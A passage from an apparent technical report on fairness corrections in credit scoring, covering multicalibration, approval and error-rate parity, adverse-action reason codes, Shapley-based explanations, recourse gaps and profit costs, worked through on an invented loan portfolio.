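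*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) describes a weaker condition that takes less data to meet. PDs must be calibrated for the population as a whole and right on average in each group. Errors within a group can still cancel out, as they do when a lender estimates only *a* for a small group. The saving in data comes with randomised predictions and disappears when there are very many groups.

### Results on credit data

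So far, multicalibration has made little difference on credit records. Hansen and colleagues ran two multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On credit-card default data, multicalibration reduced the calibration error of the worst-off group by at most about 1 percentage point for models that were already well calibrated overall, such as logistic regression and random forests. It helped poorly calibrated models more, but a single isotonic regression fitted to everybody did about as well and needed no tuning.

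Gains were larger, at 3 to 7 points, on US mortgage applications. But the outcome in that dataset is whether the application succeeded, so the result concerns predictions of lenders' decisions, not repayment. For a neural network, the worst-off group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to the correction, while accuracy was highest with 10%. Using 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

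*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The user specifies features instead of groups, and the method trains boosted trees on those features and the existing score to find regions where the score is wrong. It repeats this until performance on held-out data stops improving. The method cut multicalibration error by 56% on average across 11 datasets, but by only 4% on 30,000 credit-card records.

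These results don't show that lenders can skip recalibration, because both studies tested an easier case than a blind model faces. Their groups came from columns such as sex, age and education, which the models could apparently use. A model with a borrower's group as an input can learn that group's level of risk during training. A blind model can't, which causes the errors that Coots and colleagues found. A lender should therefore plot its own blind model's calibration curves before deciding whether a correction is worthwhile.

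It will have complete outcomes only for the people it approved. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, offer a way to measure the error with partial records. The user needs a sample of known defaulters, a sample of all applicants with unknown outcomes, and the overall default rate. The error for one group at one PD is then:

overall default rate × share of defaulters in the cell − PD × share of applicants in the cell

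For group B at a PD of 13.4%, this is 8.72% × 24.8% − 13.4% × 12%, or 0.55% of all applicants. Dividing by the cell's 12% share shows that the blind model understates the cell's risk by 4.6 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require knowing which applicants in the second sample would default.

However, the method assumes that the known defaulters are a random sample of everyone who would default, whereas a lender's known defaulters all passed its cutoff. The invented lender, using its blind model, would have no known defaulters with Z=1, so the formula would give a default rate of zero for those applicants. To use the method, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

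## Moving cutoffs or scores to equalise approvals or errors

Group recalibration makes the PDs accurate, and the approval rates follow from them. In the invented portfolio, that meant no loans for group B. A lender can instead choose an outcome, such as equal approval rates, and move the cutoffs or scores until it reaches that outcome. This leaves the model and its feature effects unchanged.

### Approval parity on the portfolio

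With a 12% cutoff, the blind model approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. To bring group B up to 80%, the lender has to approve 800 of the 1,200 group B members with a recent short-term loan. All 1,200 have a PD of 13.4%, so no cutoff can separate the 800 from the rest, and the lender has to choose them at random. If applicants had many different scores, a higher cutoff for group B would equalise approval rates without random selection.

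Of the 800 extra borrowers, 656 repay and 144 default, a rate of 18%. The lender could also reach parity by approving fewer people in group A:

| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 80% | 40% | 7,200 | 496 | 6.9% |
| Parity, raising B | 80% | 80% | 8,000 | 640 | 8.0% |
| Parity, same number of loans | 72% | 72% | 7,200 | 573 | 8.0% |
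| Parity, lowering A | 40% | 40% | 4,000 | 304 | 7.6% |

All three parity rules pass the same test, but under the last one the lender helps nobody in group B and refuses 3,200 people in group A whose default rate is 6%. A lender that promises parity should therefore also state the level at which it will equalise the groups.

Raising group B's approvals leaves the inflated effect of Z in place. The 1,600 people in group A who have a short-term loan are still refused, although their default rate is 10%, while people in group B with the same score and an 18% default rate get loans. Recalibrating first would not change this, because when a fixed share of a group is approved, who gets a loan depends only on how its members rank.

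The error rates also move closer together. The share of good borrowers refused in group B falls from 58.9% to 19.6%, close to the 19.3% in group A. The two rates nearly match because the score barely separates good borrowers from bad ones. With a score that separated them better, equal approval rates would leave a larger gap between the groups' error rates.

### Equalised odds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed adjusting a finished score to equalise errors. Their "equalised odds" is the same criterion as error-rate parity. They also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in each group.

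Equal opportunity needs one cutoff per group. As a group's cutoff loosens, the share of its good borrowers approved rises from 0 to 100%, so the lender can always find cutoffs at which the groups match. Equalised odds has to match the share of bad borrowers approved as well, and one cutoff per group is usually not enough. The procedure is:

1. For every possible cutoff, compute the shares of good and bad borrowers approved in each group.
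2. Work out which pairs of shares each group could reach if the lender chose at random between two cutoffs.
3. Keep the pairs that every group can reach, and pick the most profitable.
4. Apply each group's cutoff, or its lottery, to new applicants.

The lottery can only make a group's decisions less accurate, so the procedure brings the better-predicted groups down to the level of the worst-predicted one. Suppose the invented lender keeps its lottery in group B, where it approves 80.4% of good borrowers and 78.0% of bad ones. In group A, the 12% cutoff approves 80.7% of good borrowers and 70.6% of bad ones. To match group B, the lender has to approve more of group A's bad borrowers without approving more of its good ones. It would refuse 970 of the 6,400 safer people by lot and approve 988 of the 1,600 riskier ones. The number of loans hardly changes, but 41 more default.

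Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had collected for its report to Congress. The data cover Asian, Black, Hispanic and white consumers, and people are classed as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months. The paper assumes a lender that breaks even at a default rate of 18%, so one bad loan cancels the gain from about 4.6 good ones. This lender profits most by setting a separate cutoff for each group, at the score where 18% of that group's members default.

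| Rule | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Approval parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity thus costs less than a quarter as much as approval parity. With a single cutoff, good Black borrowers had a much harder time qualifying than other good borrowers, and under approval parity they had an easier time. These figures are a historical starting point, not a forecast for a lender today. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account because it shows the difference between the criteria more clearly. This is far more common than default on a single new loan. At the score where 18% of borrowers default on some account, about 2% default on a new loan.

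They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a better incentive to predict accurately. With a single cutoff, good borrowers lose out when the lender predicts their group's repayment badly. Equal opportunity shifts that loss to the lender, who can reduce it by predicting better.

The method cannot separate biased feature effects from unbiased ones. Hardt and colleagues construct one case where the best score draws on a feature that merely reveals group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and another where it uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment. The scores, groups and outcomes have identical statistics in both cases, so any correction based only on those statistics is the same for both.

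### Separate cutoffs for lower-income neighbourhoods

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) applied equal opportunity to neighbourhoods, comparing people in low- and moderate-income areas with everyone else. The typical income in these areas is under 80% of that in the surrounding metropolitan area. The category comes from the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in underserved areas.

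The researchers used a sample of Equifax credit files from 2000 to 2021, leaving out anyone already 90 days behind on payments. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to predict who would fall that far behind on any account within two years. They refitted the models every few years and always tested them on later data. They measured profit as the number of good borrowers approved minus four times the number of bad borrowers approved.

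In the most recent training data, the single cutoff that maximised this profit for the boosted-tree model approved 85% of good borrowers in lower-income areas and 91% in other areas. Meursault and colleagues then relaxed the cutoff for lower-income areas until it also approved 91% of good borrowers there, and left the cutoff for other areas unchanged. Nobody approved under the single cutoff loses a loan this way, whereas Hardt and colleagues' version would tighten the cutoff slightly for the better-off group.

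On later data, closing the gap cost about 0.6% of profit. Good borrowers who qualified rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of the lower-income population, and defaulters who qualified rose from 2.3% to 4.1%, or about five more good borrowers for each additional defaulter. These shares don't fit the profit figure. The paper's formula subtracts four times the increase in defaulters from the increase in good borrowers, which gives a gain (9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 points), not a loss. The cost looks small either way, but the 0.6% figure can't be treated as precise.

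The boosted-tree model with equalised cutoffs earned slightly more than the logistic regression with a single cutoff (just under 995 against just under 990, where 1,000 is the best result). Meursault and colleagues therefore suggest that lenders introduce separate cutoffs when they upgrade their models, though lenders would still give up some of the gain from the upgrade. The study assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing accounts.

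### Reversing decisions near the cutoff

Reject-option classification changes only borderline decisions. It approves disadvantaged applicants within a band around the cutoff and turns down advantaged applicants in the same band (*BiMi Sheets*, 2025). The name comes from classifiers that can leave uncertain cases unlabelled.

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, justify changing decisions near the cutoff with a model of a prejudiced decision-maker, who scores people on merit and then adds or subtracts a little according to their group. This bias changes the outcome only for people close to the cutoff. The argument fits records of past human decisions, such as loan approvals, better than it fits default records, because a default is not a decision-maker's judgement.

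For a lender, the rule is equivalent to setting a separate cutoff for each group. A band of 2 points either side of 12% gives group B a cutoff of 14% and group A a cutoff of 10%. In the portfolio, the lender then approves everyone in group B but still only 80% of group A, so it overshoots parity. With a finer range of scores, the lender could tune the width of the band.

*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) describes the same idea in terms of error weights. Refusing a good applicant from the disadvantaged group, or approving a bad one from the other group, counts θ ÷ (1 − θ) times as much as the opposite mistake, or 1.5 times as much when θ is 0.6. The advantage of this version is that the lender has to state how much extra weight it gives those errors.

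### Giving both groups the same distribution of scores

Cutoffs that equalise approvals today may not do so after the lender changes how much risk it accepts. *findr* (2026) raises this problem for credit scoring, where cutoffs change with funding and regulation.

One solution is to change the scores so that every cutoff gives parity. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, do this by rank. Someone riskier than 70% of their own group gets a weighted average of the scores found at that rank in each group:

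new score = share of A × A's score at that rank + share of B × B's score at that rank

In the portfolio, the safest 40% of each group keep their blind PD of 6.9%, and the riskiest 20% keep theirs of 13.4%. Between those ranks, group A has 6.9% and group B has 13.4%, so everyone there gets 0.8 × 6.9% + 0.2 × 13.4% = 8.2%. A lottery again breaks ties, and two thirds of group B's members with short-term loans move from 13.4% to 8.2%. A 12% cutoff now approves 80% of each group, as before, while an 8% cutoff approves 40% of each.

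Of all the ways to make the groups' score distributions identical, this one gives the smallest average squared change in scores. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) proves a similar result for the average absolute change. The method needs only scores and group labels, not repayment records, so a lender can include applicants it refused. But Chzhen and colleagues guarantee only that the expected gap between the distributions is at most 6 ÷ √(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. For 2,000 people this limit is 13 percentage points, though the actual gap would usually be much smaller.

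As with reweighting, the lender needs separately calibrated PDs for pricing. During training, *findr* instead penalises differences between the groups' score distributions, comparing people who repaid separately from people who defaulted. This makes later cutoff changes less disruptive but doesn't guarantee equal error rates at any particular cutoff.

### Whether the extra loans help the people who get them

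All these methods approve people whom the lender would otherwise refuse, and some of them will default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked when that leaves the group worse off. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal changes nothing. The expected change is:

75 × chance of repaying − 150 × chance of defaulting

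If a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as much as repayment raises it, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of default is below one third. As a lender approves more of a group, starting with the safest, the group's average score first rises, then falls, and may end up lower than if the lender had approved nobody, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. A lender that maximises profit never causes active harm, provided its loss from a default is larger, relative to its gain from repayment, than the borrower's. It then stops approving applicants before it reaches those whose scores would be expected to fall.

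Approval parity can cause active harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the rate the lender would choose for the other group would lower its average score. When the disadvantaged group is that small, the lender earns most of its profit from the larger group and sets the common approval rate to suit that group.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on the 2003 scores for Black and white consumers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, approval parity lowered Black consumers' average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone and parity did not lower that average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can in other cases, and that it can even approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than profit maximisation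 does.

In the invented portfolio, the 800 extra borrowers in group B default at 18%, so their scores change by an average of 75 × 0.82 − 150 × 0.18 = +34.5 points, although the 144 who default lose 150 points each. The average would turn negative only if a default removed more than about 4.6 times as many points as a repayment added. The objection is therefore stronger against parity rules that approve applicants far down the ranking than against modest changes in the cutoff.

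Liu and colleagues point out that if a lender systematically underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends the group too little, and fairness rules are less likely to raise lending too far. That doesn't help much in the United States, where Bakker and colleagues found that scores make the opposite error, understating Black borrowers' risk. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the cutoff that most improves the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit, instead of aiming for parity.

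Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reply that loosening the cutoff somewhat can benefit both sides. Applicants just below the lender's break-even point cost it very little, and those who repay return as safer customers. If the lender gains and loses only on loans it makes, any rise in scores after repayment is enough for a slightly looser cutoff to reduce its later losses. In their simulation, which used the same 2003 data and Liu and colleagues' score changes for borrowers, the lender did better on returning applicants with a cutoff of about 580 for Black consumers than with its original 655.

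The result held when the lender aimed to reduce refusals in whichever group had the most, which left white applicants' cutoff unchanged. When it aimed to close the gap between groups, it also raised white applicants' cutoff, and its losses were lowest when it ignored fairness. The comparison counts only the second round of lending, after scores have changed, and leaves out the cost of the looser cutoff in the first.

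Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which credit scores could fall after a default but never rise. Looser cutoffs made Black applicants less likely to repay, yet the lender's accuracy improved because more of its later refusals were correct. A lender that loosens a cutoff should therefore track borrowers' repayment and credit scores as well as its own error rates.

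## How corrections change the explanations given to applicants

A lender that refuses an applicant usually has to give specific reasons, called reason codes. Software typically chooses them by finding the features that raised the applicant's PD the most. A correction changes how much features contribute to the PD, so the reasons can change even for applicants the lender would have refused anyway. If the lender corrects the model but doesn't update the reason software, its letters will give reasons based on the old model.

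### The duty to give reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, the rule that puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains to the trade association's members. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on the rule. Several points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* matter for a corrected model:

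- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repayment. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.
- The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" will do.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help.

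The commentary also suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. A lender that relies partly on a credit bureau's score must also disclose up to four key factors behind that score, but these do not count as the lender's own reasons.

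In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices, one of which dealt with complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the regulation.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) concerned a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release. The court had earlier held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox puts it.

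The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumer borrowers further rights when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and have the decision reviewed. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

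The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). It is unclear whether this right already covers credit scoring, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the right's start date, but Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the rules classifying such systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, after an amendment in July 2026.

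The date when the AI Act's right to an explanation takes effect hardly matters for most consumer loans, because the right applies only where no other EU law provides one. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) interprets this to mean that the GDPR comes first. It also quotes the EU Court of Justice's requirement that a firm explain the procedure and principles it actually used, which goes further than the list of factors given to American applicants. A lender would presumably have to mention a separate step in which it converts scores by group.

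### Splitting a PD into contributions

To name the factors behind a refusal, the lender has to divide the applicant's PD among the features. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the tool that Vilarino and Vicente used on postcodes, is based on them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the average applicant, and compute its PD.
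2. Replace the baseline's features with the applicant's own, one at a time, and note how much the PD changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features.
4. Average each feature's changes over all the orders.

As a formula, with d features:

contribution of feature j = (1 ÷ d) × sum over all sets u without j of [PD(u and j) − PD(u)] ÷ (number of sets without j that are the same size as u)

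PD(u) is the prediction when the features in u have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline.

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) lists four conditions that only the Shapley formula meets in full. The contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's PD and the baseline PD. Two features that always make the same difference to the prediction must receive the same contribution, and a feature that never changes the prediction must receive zero. If two models are added together, each feature's contributions from the two models must also be added.

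If the features' effects simply add up, the order makes no difference and the formula shrinks to:

contribution = feature effect × (applicant's value − baseline value)

### A refusal after group recalibration

For example, the lender approves an applicant from group B without a recent short-term loan (Z=0) under the blind model but refuses the same applicant after group recalibration, at a PD of 14%. Recalibrated PDs in the portfolio are 6%, plus 4 percentage points for a short-term loan and 8 for belonging to group B.

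The average PD of all applicants is 8.72%. Z averages 0.28 because 28% of applicants have a short-term loan, and the group value averages 0.2 because 20% belong to group B. So Z contributes 4 × (0 − 0.28) = −1.12 points and the group contributes 8 × (1 − 0.2) = +6.4 points. Together they account for the 5.28-point difference between 8.72% and 14%.

The same refusal looks quite different against other baselines:

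| Baseline | Baseline PD | Contribution of Z | Contribution of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8.72% | −1.12 | +6.4 |
| Approved applicants closest to the cutoff | 10% | −4 | +8 |
| Group B's own average | 16.4% | −2.4 | 0 |

When the applicant is compared with group B's average, group membership contributes nothing, because everyone in the comparison belongs to group B. The applicant looks safer than that average but is still refused. The first two rows correspond to the comparisons that the CFPB's commentary suggests, and in both, group membership is the only factor that counts against the applicant.

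A lender could end up with the third baseline without meaning to hide anything. If it fits a separate mapping for each group, it may well run its explanation software separately for each group too.

With more features, this mistake produces a false reason. Suppose the lender also scores recent applications for other credit, which half of each group have made and which add 1 percentage point to the PD. Our applicant has made some, so their PD is 14.5%. Against group B's average, recent applications contribute +0.5 points, Z contributes −2.4 and the group nothing, so the letter would list "recent applications for credit" as the only reason. If the applicant stopped applying elsewhere and came back later, their PD would be 13.5% and they would be refused again.

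Mase and colleagues regard the choice between definitions of importance as essentially philosophical. The lender already knows what its model would predict for any combination of features, so no further data could show which explanation is correct. That seems right in general, but a refusal letter only has to give the principal reasons for the refusal, and in this case the lender can check them by changing one feature at a time. Changing only the applicant's group lowers the PD from 14.5% to 6.5%, well below the cutoff, whereas changing only the record of recent applications does not reverse the refusal. A list of reasons without the group therefore omits the principal one, which the commentary forbids.

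The commentary's rule for mixed systems supports the same conclusion. When a lender uses both a scoring system and a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. Here the applicant passed on the blind score and failed only after the group mapping. The rule was written for human judgement, not a second calculation, but its logic extends easily to the mapping.

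So the accurate reason is "you belong to group B", and a lender could hardly put that in a letter without admitting that it treats people differently because of a protected attribute. Accurate PDs therefore lead to a refusal that the lender cannot comfortably explain. In the EU this problem should arise less often for race, because the consumer credit directive excludes special categories of data from the assessment. Those categories include ethnic origin but not sex or age.

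The applicant also has no recourse, meaning a change that would reverse the refusal, because Z is already 0. Members of group B who do have a recent short-term loan could wait until it is no longer recent, but that would only lower their PD from 18% to 14%. None of the 2,000 people in group B can get under the cutoff by changing anything in their files.

Under the blind model, by contrast, every refused applicant could reverse the decision by letting the short-term loan age. But this was partly because of the biased effect, since the PD would fall by 6.5 points instead of the correct 4. Even those 4 points may reflect the kind of person who takes out short-term loans, in which case waiting would not make any applicant less likely to default.

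### How the other corrections change the reasons

The table shows an applicant in group B with a recent short-term loan under several of the corrections. Contributions are relative to the average of all applicants under the same model. The cutoff is 10% for reweighting and the direct correction, because the lender would approve everyone at 12% under either one.

| Model | Cutoff | PD | What raises the PD | Would losing the loan record reverse a refusal? |
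|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 12% | 13.4% | loan +4.7 | yes, PD falls to 6.9% |
| Reweighted | 10% | 11.4% | loan +2.7 | yes, PD falls to 7.7% |
| Direct correction (Pope and Sydnor) | 10% | 11.6% | loan +2.9 | yes, PD falls to 7.6% |
| Group recalibration | 12% | 18% | group +6.4, loan +2.9 | no, PD falls to 14% |
| Z fixed at 1 for everyone | 12% | 13.4% | nothing | no, PD stays at 13.4% |

Reweighting shrinks the effect of Z itself and leaves the group out of the score, so the reason given to the applicant is still something in the credit file that they can act on. The same is true of the direct correction.

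When a model has several features, a correction may change the order of the reasons. Suppose a second feature is as common as short-term loans, is unrelated to the group, and adds 5 points of risk. For an applicant with both, the blind model attributes 4.7 points to the loan and 3.6 to the other feature. After the direct correction, the loan accounts for 2.9 points, so the other feature becomes the first reason in the letter. If the lender lists only the few largest reasons, a feature whose effect was inflated may drop off the list, as it should.

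If a lender uses a reweighted score for approvals and a calibrated PD for pricing, the reasons for a refusal have to come from the approval score. If the lender ran its explanation software on a group-calibrated PD instead, the software would list the group as the main factor, with 6.4 points, even though the group played no part in the decision.

Neutralising a feature means fixing it at one value for every applicant, which removes it from the reasons. Everyone has the same value, including the average applicant, so the feature's contribution is always zero. In the German example, Hurlin and colleagues treated every borrower as having no telephone. A lender using that tree could not give the telephone as a reason, and a refused applicant would gain nothing by getting one. The software that generates the reasons has to use the fixed value too. If it uses the applicant's real data and the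 original model, it may still list the telephone.

The fixed value can also raise everyone's PD. In the German example, the number of approvals fell. Some of the newly refused applicants might have been approved if the lender had picked a different value, but no feature in their files would show this. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the invented lender fixes Z at 1 and refuses all 10,000 applicants. Nobody differs from the average, so the lender can only tell them that their score was too low, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason.

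Moving cutoffs does not change any feature's contribution, but the contributions may no longer explain the decision. When the invented lender used a lottery to reach approval parity, the people it refused in group B had the same files as others with Z=1 whom it approved. The reason "recent short-term loan" applies to all of them, and only the draw determined who was refused. Under equalised odds, the lender also refused by lottery some people in group A whose PD was below the average for all applicants, so nothing in their files counts against them.

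Szepannek and Lübke's method takes the group out of a feature before fitting the model. A short-term loan then adds 3.2 points to the PD of someone in group A and 1.6 points to that of someone in group B, which can be enough for the lender to refuse the first and approve the second. The lender would give the first person "recent short-term loan" as the reason, and that person would have no way of knowing that the same loan had counted half as much for someone in group B.

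### Whether recourse is equally hard for each group

A model can refuse the same share of each group and still leave the refused applicants in one group further from approval. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) call this masked inequality in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*. In their example, two applicants are otherwise comparable, but one needs an extra $200 of income to qualify and the other needs $400. They define effort as the smallest weighted amount of feasible change that would get a refused applicant approved, and compare the average effort of each group.

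On real mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved, even when the model passed the usual tests of approval rates and error rates. Fang and colleagues added a penalty for unequal effort to the training, which cut the gap by more than half with modest changes to the predictions. A second version allowed for knock-on effects, such as a rise in income that also lowers the debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90% but changed the predictions more. Both versions depend on weights for how hard each change is, and the second also depends on an assumed model of how the features affect each other.

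Cavus and Yardimci asked whether the standard corrections reduce such gaps as a side effect. They used five datasets and three types of model. For each refused applicant they looked for a counterfactual, a nearby profile that the model would approve, with the protected attribute held fixed. They measured three things and compared the groups on each:

- proximity, the distance between the applicant's profile and the approved one
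- sparsity, the number of features that would have to change
- minimality, how far past the cutoff the approved profile lands

The analysis covers 3,357 counterfactuals. Reweighting often improved the usual fairness measures, but it raised the average proximity gap against the disadvantaged group from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Uniform resampling raised the gap to 0.0125. Preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes borderline cases, cut the minimality gap from 0.200 to 0.0925.

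The proximity gaps are small. The distance is the average size of the change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. In a model with 20 features, a gap of 0.0121 is equivalent to moving one feature by about a quarter of its range, and the increase due to reweighting is equivalent to moving it by about 9%. The differences in proximity between the corrections are still statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

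The evidence for a gain from preferential resampling is much weaker. Differences in minimality as large as those observed would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.580), as would those in sparsity (p = 0.706). Minimality is also an odd measure of hardship, because it captures how far the suggested profile overshoots the cutoff, not how hard that profile is to reach. Cavus and Yardimci call preferential resampling promising, and these results support no stronger claim.

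The samples are also small. For each model, Cavus and Yardimci took at most 50 refused applicants from each group, and in the German data they had only 14 from the disadvantaged group and 22 from the other. Their measure sets a gap to zero whenever it favours the disadvantaged group, so random noise alone gives a positive average, which is larger in smaller samples. Two of the five comparisons are also only loosely related to lending discrimination, since one dataset predicts income and another divides people by the age of their oldest account.

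They suggest, but did not test, that reweighting moves the boundary towards regions where the data contain few people from the disadvantaged group, so that the nearest approved profile is further away. A simpler explanation may be that the correction gets the applicants nearest the cutoff approved, which leaves only those further away in the average. Suppose that a lender with a 12% cutoff refuses three people from a group, with PDs of 13%, 13% and 22%. They are on average 4 points from approval. A correction lowers all three PDs by 2 points, so the lender approves the first two. The remaining applicant is 8 points from approval, so the average distance among the group's refused applicants has doubled, although everyone in the group is better off. A lender can rule this out by comparing the same people before and after the correction.

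Recourse gaps also depend on the method the lender uses to search for advice. What-If, which copies the nearest real applicant whom the model approves, made the gaps significantly worse. MOC, which builds new profiles and balances several goals at once, brought the gaps in proximity and sparsity close to zero on every dataset. A recourse gap may therefore come from a flaw in the advice software, so it would be sensible to try a second search method before changing the credit model.

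In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation on Credit Scoring*, Ma, Fabian and Lessmann used several real datasets to compare corrections applied before, during and after training. No method was best on all three of accuracy, fairness and the quality of counterfactual explanations. Some improved fairness but worsened accuracy or explanations, and others did the reverse. The result is preliminary, as they plan to add datasets and robustness checks, but it is consistent with Cavus and Yardimci's conclusion that a lender can't assume a fairer model gives fairer advice.

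### Explanations that conceal bias

Explanations might also reveal whether a model discriminates. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) proposed testing for this with the Shapley value of the protected attribute, where a value close to zero would indicate approval parity. They tried the test on COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, by training a second model to imitate its scores using race as one of the inputs. The average absolute contribution of race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random.

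The test is uninformative when applied directly to a blind model, because a feature that the model doesn't use always has a Shapley value of zero. The invented lender's blind model would pass while approving 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

Mase and colleagues avoid this with a cohort version that never feeds the model an altered profile. It starts with the average prediction for everyone, narrows the comparison to people who match the applicant on one characteristic after another, and records how the average changes. Any characteristic in the data can therefore have a contribution, even if the model doesn't use it. On COMPAS, which does not use race, being Black raised the chance of a high-risk prediction for every Black defendant, by 0.067 on average, and being white lowered it for every white defendant, by 0.101 on average.

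In the portfolio, someone in group B with a recent short-term loan has a blind PD of 13.4%, 4.7 points above average. Ordinary Shapley values attribute all 4.7 points to the loan. The cohort version attributes 3.7 to the loan and 1.0 to the group. For someone in group A with the same loan, it attributes 5.0 points to the loan and −0.3 to the group.

This is useful to an auditor but not for refusal letters, which may name only factors that the lender scored. It also does not identify biased feature effects. Even if the groups were equally risky at each value of Z, the cohort version would give group membership a nonzero attribution, because more of group B's members have short-term loans.

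An explanation can also follow the rules while concealing the real reason. Suppose the lender adds features that together identify group B, such as the type of phone and the shops an applicant uses. A flexible blind model would then give our applicant with Z=0 a PD of 14%, just as the group-aware model did, and ordinary Shapley values would divide the same +6.4 points among the new features. The letter would list "type of phone" and "shopping history". Both reasons would comply, because the lender scored those factors and the commentary allows reasons whose link to repayment is obscure. The applicant would not learn that the features stand in for group membership, and changing phones would help only to the extent that it made the applicant look like a member of group A.

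*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, describes deliberate ways to hide discrimination. Researchers have built models that discriminate but whose SHAP explanations look fair. SHAP and similar tools test the model on artificial combinations of features, some of which no real applicant could have, so a dishonest lender can build a model that discriminates on realistic files and uses a harmless rule on the artificial ones. In another trick, known as fairwashing, the lender shows an auditor a simpler, fair-looking model in place of the real one.

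Their survey also covers models that give people the same outcome for different reasons. In their example, two applicants who differ only in their group both get loans, but debt counts more heavily against one and income counts more in favour of the other. A crude group recalibration can cause this kind of difference by accident. When the invented lender adjusted only each group's overall level, a short-term loan came to count for more in group B than in group A, although its true effect is the same in both. Refusal letters in both groups would read "recent short-term loan", and since an American lender doesn't have to say how much a factor counted, nobody could see the difference from the letters.

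Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after the fact can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Their argument is persuasive for an outsider who can only query the model. A lender has the model itself, the repayment records and perhaps some estimate of each borrower's group, so it can check each group's calibration and the feature effects directly. It needs Shapley values for the letters to applicants, where they are useful as long as the baseline is the same for everyone and the software explains the score that decided the application.

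## What the corrections cost in accuracy and profit

To compare the corrections in money, suppose the invented lender earns 3 on every repaid loan and loses 22 on every default. The average profit per loan is then 3 × (1 − default rate) − 22 × default rate, which simplifies to 3 − 25 × default rate. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 12%, which is its cutoff.

| Group | Z | Loans | Default rate | Average profit per loan | Profit from approving them all |
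|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6,400 | 6% | +1.50 | +9,600 |
| A | 1 | 1,600 | 10% | +0.50 | +800 |
| B | 0 | 800 | 14% | −0.50 | −400 |
| B | 1 | 1,200 | 18% | −1.50 | −1,800 |

The blind model approves the two rows with Z=0. Of those 7,200 borrowers, 6,704 repay and 496 default, so the profit is 6,704 × 3 − 496 × 22 = 9,200. The other rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Profit | Change from blind model |
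|---|---|---|---|---|---|
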